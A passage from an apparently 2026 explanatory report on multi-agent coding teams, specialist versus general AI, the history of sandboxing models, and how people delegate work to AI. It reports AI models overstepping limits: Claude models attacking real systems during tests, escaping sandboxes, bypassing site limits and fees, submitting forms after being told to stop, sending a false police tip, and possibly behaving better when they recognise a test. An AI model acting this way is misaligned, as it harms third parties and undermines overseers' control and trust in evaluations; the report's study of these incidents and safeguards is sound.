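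Subagents helped more on hard tasks, where agents had to rebuild a program they could run but whose code they couldn't see. The researchers suspected single agents stopped too early, so they added one sentence to the single agent's instructions, telling it to explore the original program thoroughly first and check every behaviour it had recorded.

| Model | Single agent's score | Change with subagents | Change with the extra sentence |
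|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | +6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the added sentence produced most of the improvement that subagents had produced. It raised the cost to 1.5 times that of the plain single agent, while subagents raised it to nearly four times. GPT-6.1 Sol already kept working for longer by itself, so neither change helped much. The evidence covers only three models from one company, but it suggests that a better model can do alone some of what used to require a team of agents.

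The rest of the gain had other sources. In runs of up to 20 hours, single agents tended to keep making small changes to the same code. Clearing the conversation every three hours and letting the agent continue from its existing files sped up its progress at first. A subagent gets this benefit automatically, because it begins with an empty conversation. Teams also wrote better-organised code. On one task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team used 22 files. GPT-6.1 Sol divided its code into more files even when it worked alone.

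Whether subagents help also depends on the length of the job. Li and colleagues compared Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with subagents on and off, in 2,124 runs. For short bug fixes, subagents left Codex's success rate unchanged and lowered Claude Code's from 83 to 59 percent. On the longest projects, they raised Claude Code's rate from 7.1 to 21.4 percent. That was a rise from two to six of 28 projects, so its size is uncertain, but all three products also passed more of the individual tests on these projects. Although subagents can work in parallel, they increased average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and task set, partly because agents waited for one another or overwrote each other's files.

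#### Where to put the extra agents

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, asked which part of a project benefits most from helper agents. Their teams did better than single agents at rebuilding programs but cost three to seven times as much. A lead agent that used helpers only to explore the original program and plan the work did as well as one that used them throughout, at half the cost. Several agents can explore different commands at once without interfering with each other, whereas code written by several agents has to fit together.

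The planners could also be cheaper models. A team led by the strong GPT-5.6 Sol, with the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as planners, achieved 47.5 percent of an all-Sol team's gain for 13.9 percent of the extra cost. When Luna helpers wrote the code instead, the team did worse than Sol alone. The advantage of planning depended on the team having to discover what the program did. In another set of tasks, where the layout of the code was given, help with writing the code was worth more.

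Dividing a system among different models can therefore save money, much as Drexler argued. But Luna is a smaller general model, not one specialized in a particular field.

### When a computer can pick the winner

Teams did best where software could score every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on 12 long tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing machine-checkable proofs. They ran 100 agents as 100 separate attempts, one team of 100, or ten teams of ten whose members shared notes, and kept only the best result in each case. The ten teams of ten beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and the single large team on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

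They explain this with a formula. If scores follow a bell curve with average *μ* and spread *σ*, the expected best of *N* attempts is roughly

*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*).

Collaboration raises *μ*, and repeated attempts raise the second term, though with diminishing returns. On a task of classifying the points in a network, one agent averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, and one team of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. The square root is accurate only for large *N*, so I used exact values instead. They suggest that the best of 100 agents should score about 82 and the best of ten teams about 92. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so its expected score is just the average for a team of that size, and the average fell when the team grew from 64 to 100.

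At equal cost, these teams also beat several runs of the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. This is good evidence that many copies of a modest model can sometimes replace a leading one. The evidence applies to work that can be scored reliably and automatically, unlike a legal opinion or a business plan.

### Specialists and generalists at the Olympiad

Most of these comparisons involve copies of general models, or cheaper general models under a stronger one. They show when dividing the work is worthwhile, but not whether specialised AI beats general AI. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students, provides a more direct comparison.

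In July 2024, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems to attempt that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. People first translated the problems into formal language. The two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

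A year later, Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general model. Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and Google DeepMind no longer needed the separate geometry program or the human translators. The model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general-purpose reasoning model.

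Google DeepMind had prepared the general model by training it further on mathematical reasoning and giving it good solutions and hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. The 2024 systems weren't purely specialised either, since both included language models. Specialised provers also improved. In 2025 the company Harmonic reported solving five of the six problems with Aristotle, a system that writes its proofs in Lean. So specialised systems could still compete at mathematics, but they had lost their lead. They kept the advantage that a computer could check their proofs without a human judge.

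### The case for specialists in 2026

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, still cite AlphaGeometry and its successor as examples of what specialisation can achieve. They propose "societies" of small models, each specialised in one field. A small general model would receive a question about a new drug, send parts of it to a legal model and a biochemistry model, and reconcile their answers. Each specialised model would learn from carefully organised knowledge, such as a map of how diseases, genes and drugs are related. Only the relevant models would run, so the system would use far less energy, and some of the specialised models could run on a phone.

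Belova and colleagues accept that large models reason in depth about mathematics and programming, and attribute this to the precise rules and concepts those subjects already have. They expect general models to struggle in fields that lack them. That prediction is testable, but their paper is a proposal and doesn't show that a society of small experts can outperform the leading general models.

#### The penalty for compromise

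Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make a more mathematical argument in *Position* that a model trained on many tasks falls into an "Average Trap". Suppose a model had only one adjustable setting. Translation works best when it is 0, and chess when it is 10. If the tasks matter equally and errors are penalized equally in both, training settles on 5, which is right for neither. Separate models for translation and chess, each with its own setting, would both do better. In the general formula, the penalty for each task grows with the square of the distance between the shared setting and that task's ideal one.

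A real model has billions of adjustable weights and can distinguish translation from chess by its input, so one set of weights may suit both tasks. The penalty exists only if there is no such set. The paper assumes there is none instead of testing this in large models.

The second part of the argument concerns how much data learning requires. Suppose the whole range of tasks varies in *D* independent ways, but each task varies in only *d*. With *N* examples, a general learner's error shrinks roughly as *N*^(−1/*D*), while the combined error of *K* specialists shrinks as *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*). Take ten specialists, with *D* = 12 and *d* = 3. With a million examples, the general learner's error is about 0.32 and the specialists' is 0.1. With a thousand examples the order reverses, to about 0.56 and 1, because the formula adds up the errors of all ten specialists. (These figures leave out constants,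 so only the comparison matters.)

The calculation favours specialists because it assumes that the system nearly always sends a question to the right expert and that the general learner knows nothing about how the tasks are structured. It also leaves out *transfer*, in which learning one task helps with another. Liao and colleagues name Codex and Claude Code as early examples of the approach they favour, but the subagents in those products are typically copies of a general model, so they are weak evidence for separately trained experts.

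#### Are people general?

In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) defends specialisation by questioning how general human intelligence is. He is responding to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argue that intelligence means doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, one idea that explains gravity, electric forces and sound. By their definition, a vast collection of separate skills would not count as intelligence, however much it could do.

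Kilov replies that most human expertise resembles such a collection. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart disease, and experienced surgeons have little advantage on a surgical simulator they haven't used before. In one experiment, people read about a general who sent small groups of soldiers along several roads to attack a fortress together. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The story suggests the solution, which is to aim weak rays at the tumour from several directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it when nobody told them the story was relevant. Kilov concludes that an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with few connections between them, could count as a general intelligence.

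This is a good argument about what deserves the name, but it isn't a basis for predicting which kind of system developers will build, because people specialise partly for lack of time. A neurologist who could also learn cardiology in an afternoon would have little reason not to.

#### Scaling and transfer

In a 2022 paper quoted by Liao and colleagues, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind took the opposing view. They expected that training a larger model with more data and computation, on an ever wider range of tasks, could produce a generally capable agent. The Olympiad results fit this expectation, as does AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks has come largely as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy. If skills develop together in this way, a developer who wants an excellent specialist may do best to start from an excellent general model.

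Specialized models can still be the better choice when they cost less or when a field's best data is private. A hospital might train a small model on records it can't send to an AI company, and a general assistant could query that model as it would a search engine. The hospital's model would add knowledge the assistant lacked, while the assistant would still determine when to query it and how to use the answer.

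## How isolated AI systems have been in practice

A general assistant can query a hospital's private model only if someone has connected the two. Developers have been connecting language models to outside systems since 2021. At each step, they explained why they thought the new access was safe enough, and their reasons changed as the models improved.

### From a browser to a whole computer

In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model could search Microsoft's Bing, follow links, scroll and copy passages to support its answers, but it couldn't fill in forms. OpenAI's researchers explained that a model with access to forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. They judged the risk very low, because the browser didn't allow such edits and the model was too weak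 to find a way around that. They added that as models became more capable, giving them web access should require stronger evidence of safety, even during training.

Following a link can do harm, such as logging a user out or deleting a file. By convention, a request to read a web page should not change anything on the site, but many sites break this convention.

For its first few months, ChatGPT was fairly close to the old picture of a sealed, conversational AI. It could only exchange text with its users, although there were millions of them instead of one gatekeeper. Its isolation made it much less useful. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model had almost no information about events after September 2021 and couldn't look them up.

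OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT the same month. They let the model browse the web, run Python code and use other companies' services, including Expedia for travel, Instacart for groceries and Zapier, which connects to email and many other accounts. OpenAI warned that plugins could take harmful or unintended actions. Its testers had found that, without safeguards, a plugin could send fraudulent emails or bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI therefore limited the browser to fetching pages and ran the model's code in a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment, without internet access. It said this made the sandbox less useful but was the right initial trade-off. These limits covered only the browser and the sandbox, so a user who also turned on Zapier gave the same model a way to send messages.

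Programmers could already connect GPT-4 to other software without plugins, because OpenAI sold access through an *API*, an interface that lets other people's software call the model. A week after the plugin announcement, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free scaffold that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue any goal the user typed. It could search the web, save files and run code. This was very close to the "master" program that Tallinn had described to Karnofsky in 2011. By default, the user had to approve each step. The user could turn this off, though the instructions advised against doing so because it was potentially dangerous.

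Auto-GPT often got stuck and accomplished little, but the large developers were soon selling better agents. In October 2024 Anthropic let programmers give Claude control of a computer, which it operated by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce this while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, so that developers could learn from early problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, had its own virtual computer and could read a user's email and calendar. OpenAI trained it to ask before consequential steps such as purchases, and Altman advised people to give it only the access each task required.

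Approving every step becomes tedious when an agent takes many. Anthropic found that each instruction to its coding agent, Claude Code, set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes too eager when working as an agent. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the model had sent unauthorised emails to complete a task in rare cases. Anthropic rated the overall risk of the model sabotaging people's work as very low but not negligible.

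OpenAI trusted WebGPT because the model was weak and its access was narrow. Neither reason applies to an agent with a computer, an email account and the skills of a good programmer. Developers now rely on training, monitoring and requests for approval.

### Why developers did not seal their models off

The simplest explanation is that a sealed model, though it may be safer, is worth much less to customers. It can't check today's flights, read a company's files, or fix a bug and test the result.

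People can accept this explanation and still think that boxes work. Developers could put several independent barriers around an AI and keep it ignorant of how they work. Even a very intelligent system would struggle to defeat defences it knew nothing about, which might give developers enough time to test it. On this view, the obstacle is competition, because a company that spent a year testing behind barriers would lose customers to one that didn't. Anyone who could afford a few graphics chips could also connect an open-weight model to the internet at home.

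Another explanation is that writers about AI safety are partly to blame. Yudkowsky and others argued that a box could not hold a superhuman AI, and they persuaded the people who used to propose boxes to give up on them. The safety writers didn't ask for boxes either, because they thought boxes were inadequate. When OpenAI connected GPT-4 to the internet, there was no established demand that it not do so.

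Some safety writers rejected modest proposals for isolation. One proposal was to train an AI on data that left out humans and computers, keep it in a simulation, and sell only products that people could check, such as games and artwork. They usually replied that a sufficiently superhuman AI would work out where it was and escape. That may be true, but it is a poor reason to leave a much weaker AI unconfined. Such a system might have been safe to study and reset many times, even if the method stopped working later. A more practical weakness of the proposal was that an AI ignorant of people and computers would be useless for most of what customers wanted.

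The second explanation overstates how completely the field abandoned the box. Armstrong recommended boxes in 2012 as one precaution among several. A campaign for isolation would probably have failed anyway. In the month of the plugin announcement, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months, and no leading laboratory did. Isolation was a smaller request and might have had a better chance, but it would have affected products already on sale. To keep GPT-4 isolated, OpenAI would have had to stop selling API access as well as cancel the plugins, because any customer with the API could build the same connections.

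If developers moved away from isolation mainly because of its drawbacks, we would expect them to still isolate models where those drawbacks are small, such as in tests. If they had simply lost interest in isolation, we would expect them to neglect it in tests too.

### Sandboxes in training and testing

Developers isolate models in tests, though not always carefully. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company has typically run training and evaluation in sandboxes, separate from the systems that serve its customers. By that summer, it had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

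Even so, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, as in AISI's, a model attacks an imaginary target, usually with its safeguards switched off. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. But Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment online. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public collection, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

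Anthropic announced three such incidents on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests. The search missed a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, although Claude might share some blind spots with the models it was checking, since they belong to the same family.

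In these four cases, a configuration mistake had left the box open, so the models did not persuade anyone to release them or break through a barrier. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on that configuration as its only layer of defence. OpenAI's models, however, escaped from a sealed sandbox during an evaluation through a previously unknown flaw. Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box game excluded technical flaws of this kind.

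Anthropic blamed its models as well as the setup. Its preliminary view was that they had explained away evidence that the internet was real, and that they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In August it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- **Network:** The sandbox should connect only to the model's own API unless the test needs more, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.
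- **Escape trials:** Before the real test, the model should try to get out under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It should stop and report if it succeeds.
- **Solvable tasks:** Testers should confirm that the model can complete the task as set, because agents often look for a way around an impossible one.
- **Instructions:** The prompt should say "You should not access the internet", not "You do not have internet access". The first remains clear even if the sandbox has a fault, whereas a model that finds a connection after reading the second may conclude that the connection is fake.
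- **Monitoring:** A program should watch the model's reasoning and actions as they happen and end the test if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

These are serious precautions, and some resemble what advocates of boxing AI wanted. They do not apply to customers who use models with the safeguards on.

Training also affects how readily a model tries to get around its restrictions. Anthropic has tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox.

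| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell to about a twelfth in the five months between Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Some of the improvement may come from the model recognising the test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

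### Restricted release

Developers also limit who may use their most dangerous models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of Claude Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). In June Anthropic offered the full Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The public got the same underlying model under the name Fable 5, with safeguards that pass some questions to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

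Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If a Fable user asks for code to exploit a security flaw, a *classifier* (a program that sorts requests) blocks the request and an older Claude model replies. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic's large business customers can also use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, without joining the programme for verified cybersecurity users.

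Restricting who can use a model does not isolate the model. Anthropic checks the people who use Mythos, but approved organisations can connect it to their own code and networks, because it would be of little use to them otherwise. The restriction guards against criminals and spies more than against the model itself. It also reduces the number of places where the model could do something unexpected, but in each of those places Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable.

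Anthropic keeps the riskiest abilities from most customers and sells them the rest of the model, including its connections, which also fits a commercial explanation.

### Claude on real websites

The July incidents involved tests that should have been offline. Anthropic then extended its review to tests that use the live web on purpose, and to its own staff's use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports four kinds of unintended action. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data behind a restriction or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

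Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview ran its calculations on the university's server without permission. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form when it should have used a practice copy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, was told to stop before submitting a form but submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the fee, once while helping a company researcher.

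Anthropic called most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and said that, to its knowledge, no customer data was involved. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

The report gives no overall rate for such actions. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* notes that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to find rare behaviour. A few examples from so many runs could mean the rate is very low, but even a very low rate can matter in a popular product. If an agent did something like this once in a million tasks, a billion tasks would produce about a thousand cases.

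#### The Philadelphia tip

On the night of 18 July, Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Its job was to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on the department's site for unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms.

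The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank. The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought Claude was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change its view. That seems most likely, since Claude wrote the tip to fill in a form during a form-filling exercise. The police would have had no way to know this if the tip had reached them. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the department on 7 October. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

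Haiku needed no special ability to do this. A careless test gave it a web page with a form and instructions that didn't mention forms. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers kept WebGPT from using forms because they worried that a model might do harm with them to get a better score, but the harm here didn't depend on a model seeking a better score.

#### Anthropic disconnects its tests

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Previously, it had suspended access only for cybersecurity evaluations and some other high-risk ones. The company abandoned some public tests, moved others offline and began to fix or remove training tasks that reward a model for getting around restrictions. Its new blocking software stopped all the reported cases when tested on them. That is a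 minimum requirement, because stopping actions nobody has seen yet is harder. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic doubted training alone would be enough and also wanted restricted access and continuous monitoring.

US officials told AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The government did not ask the companies to isolate the models.

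Search Engine Journal found no change to web access in the products that Anthropic's customers use. Some reasons for this are not commercial: those products have safeguards that some test models lack, and evaluations contain more impossible tasks than ordinary work does. But a test can often use saved copies of web pages, while a customer who wants to book a flight needs the airline's real site. Disconnecting the products would therefore make them less useful than disconnecting the tests would, which fits the commercial explanation well. Carelessness, and perhaps the field's old lack of interest in isolating AI, may help explain why Anthropic had several incidents before it disconnected tests that it could have run offline.

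## Conversation, delegated work and AI research done by AI

A model with access to files and websites can carry out tasks as well as discuss them, but its users may still mostly want to talk. Agents do much of their work out of sight in software companies and office systems, so the popularity of chatbots is a poor guide to how much of AI's use is conversation.

### What people ask ChatGPT

The best evidence on chatbot use comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which analysed OpenAI's records. According to OpenAI, the study covered 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer accounts. Automated classifiers sorted the messages by topic and purpose. Nearly 80 percent of the conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing, and a small share were about programming.

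*What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary by the United Nations University, reports that people asked for information or advice in 49 percent of messages, told the model to do something in 40 percent, and expressed themselves in the other 11 percent. In messages about work, the share telling the model to do something was 56 percent. But over 70 percent of all messages had nothing to do with work, up from 53 percent a year earlier, according to the summary.

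"Doing" in a chat usually means writing something that a person will use. If someone wants an email to a landlord, ChatGPT drafts it and the person decides whether to send it. This is close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, and people who ask for information are using the model as an oracle. So the study supports the conversational picture for consumers, but it excluded business accounts and the API, and it dates from 2025, when few people used agents.

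### Handing over the task

Anthropic's customers include more programmers, and their use has moved further from conversation. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, that most use had been conversation a year earlier but sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks for agents. A classifier rated how much each user left to Claude's judgement, from 1 (none) to 5 (an extreme amount).

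The median session that produces a blog post or article in the chat product or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy, and about two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more of the same tasks. Among sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. The product therefore seems to have more effect than the model on how much people delegate, and people can use the same model for conversation or as an agent, depending on the product.

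People who delegate work to AI still make many of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

It is harder to say what share of all use is delegation. Anthropic calls a session *automated* if the user gives an order, with or without later corrections, and *augmented* if the user and Claude collaborate. In 2025 it classed 77 percent of business use through the API as automated, against about 50 percent of use on its chat site. The automated share of API use had fallen sharply by February 2026, but this may not mean that users were delegating less. Anthropic (2026) found in its March edition that coding was still moving from chat into automated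 API workflows, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified. The comparison between products is better evidence than this trend, because it covers the same kinds of output at the same time.

### Counting people, tokens and money

OpenAI's user totals make conversation look dominant. *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, reports that in 2025 more than 700 million people exchanged over 18 billion messages a week with ChatGPT, or about 26 per person. CTV News reported in 2026 that OpenAI had passed a billion active users, along with two million businesses. That September, OpenAI put the figure at 1.2 billion users a week. Its coding agent, Codex, had just over two million weekly users early that year, or about one for every 450 people using ChatGPT.

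Figures for computation give a different impression. The table compares figures OpenAI (2025) gave at its October developer conference with those in a later OpenAI announcement.

| | October 2025 | Early 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | Over 800 million | Over 900 million | About 1.1 times |
| Tokens a minute through the API | 6 billion | Over 15 billion | About 2.5 times |

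OpenAI's API traffic of fifteen billion tokens a minute comes to about 21.6 trillion a day. At its 2025 level of use, ChatGPT would have matched that only if the average message had taken more than 8,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article. Some of the API traffic is also conversation, because other companies build chatbots on OpenAI's models. But programs can call a model all night and aren't limited by how much a person can read and type in a day, so computation can keep growing after nearly everyone who wants a chatbot has one.

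The number of tokens a task uses is related to its value but measures it imperfectly, since a short answer about a dangerous combination of drugs may be worth far more than a long program that nobody runs. In the June Economic Index, conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used 2.5 times as many tokens. Pharmacists were an exception, earning nearly three times as much as statistical assistants although conversations about their work used only a twentieth as many tokens.

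Revenue gives a result between those of the other two measures. Businesses supplied more than 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, and the company expected business revenue to equal consumer revenue by the end of the year. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic depends more on businesses and programmers, so its faster growth suggests that spending is shifting towards delegated work. However, revenue doesn't measure what free users gain, and Todd thinks competition from open-source models tends to keep prices below what AI is worth to buyers.

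Most people who use AI mainly talk to it, but most of the computation probably already goes to AI running inside other processes. The two uses bring in similar revenue.

### How much of a project can people delegate?

Much delegated work consists of small pieces that somebody else fits together. Mazeika and colleagues created the Remote Labor Index in 2025 to test whether AI agents could take on whole projects. They collected 240 real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median job had taken a professional about 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent's score is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would find its work at least as good.

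The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Whether an AI that scores 41 percent is worth trying depends on the cost of trying it. Suppose a professional charges $200, an AI attempt costs $20 and the client spends $40 worth of time checking the result. If the attempt fails, the client hires the professional. Trying the AI first would then cost an average of $255 at a success rate of 2.5 percent, $218 at 21 percent and about $177 at 41.3 percent. With these invented prices, trying the AI first saves money only if it succeeds more than 30 percent of the time, so the rise from 21 to 41 percent matters more to this client than the earlier and nearly as large rise from 2.5 to 21 percent.

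The index covers only projects that a client can describe completely in advance. It leaves out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, such as tutoring or project management. It is therefore good evidence that people can delegate a large share of well-specified digital projects, but much weaker evidence about whole jobs.

### A program that rewrites itself, or a laboratory full of agents

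AI development may be the most consequential work to delegate to AI. In the older picture of an intelligence explosion, a program repeatedly improves its own source code. Yudkowsky called a program built to start this cycle a "seed AI". The cycle could run inside one computer without collaborators, so it fit the idea of a single sealed mind.

A language model's abilities lie in its billions of weights, and neither people nor models know how to make it much more intelligent by editing those weights directly. Developers get a better model by changing the training data, code or method and then training again, at great expense. To help with this work, an AI needs access to chips, data and other people's experiments, so it works inside a research organisation, alongside many other agents and the people who direct them.

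A few experiments come closer to the older picture, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several of them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps versions according to their scores on programming tests. But these changes affect the scaffold, while the model's weights and parts of the search stay fixed. Other agents help to train a separate model. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the last stages of training a smaller model, saving the company's researchers several weeks.

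Anthropic itself now resembles the second picture. Reuters reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by then, agents directed by employees logged six hours for every hour that employees worked.

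That ratio exaggerates how much the agents get done. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports another finding from the same study, that agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person. If the six hours include the waiting, the agents actively work for little more than one hour. Even then, employees can't keep up with the output, since Wilmers and colleagues calculated that non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

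### How much of the research does Claude do?

Anthropic has published two main measures. The first is the share of the company's code that Claude writes. It was 80 percent when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that the share had passed 90 percent by September and that the amount of code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

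A tenfold increase in code need not mean ten times as much progress. Agents can write tests and trial versions that nobody would have paid an engineer to write, and people still choose what to build. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, their median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though people's estimates of their own productivity are also unreliable. The State of AI points out that this estimate was about half the increase that the company's count of code suggested at the time.

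The second measure covers research as a whole. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other records of internal work and rated each piece of work on a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI working alone. The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI, which had divided AI research into more than sixty tasks. The two levels that matter most are these:

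- **Level 3, collaborates:** Claude does large parts of the work under close direction. For example, a researcher might ask it to write a program that prepares training data, check the program, and then ask it to start a training run.
- **Level 4, leads:** Claude does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises. The researcher might ask whether a new mix of data improves a model's mathematics, and Claude would set up the experiments, run them and report back.

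In August 2026, Anthropic rated more than 90 percent of its AI R&D work at level 3 or above. It put 26 percent at level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none at level 5. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the company acknowledged the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Because so much of the work is at level 3, a slightly looser reading of "most of the work" could move a good deal of it to level 4. But if Anthropic rated every month in the same way, the six-month rise is too large to dismiss as a matter of wording.

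Neither measure shows how much faster the research goes. The evaluation group METR tried to find out between August and October, using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. According to Globaia's summary of the results, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup, mainly by helping researchers. AI working alone had not yet made highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

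### Two tests of complete research projects

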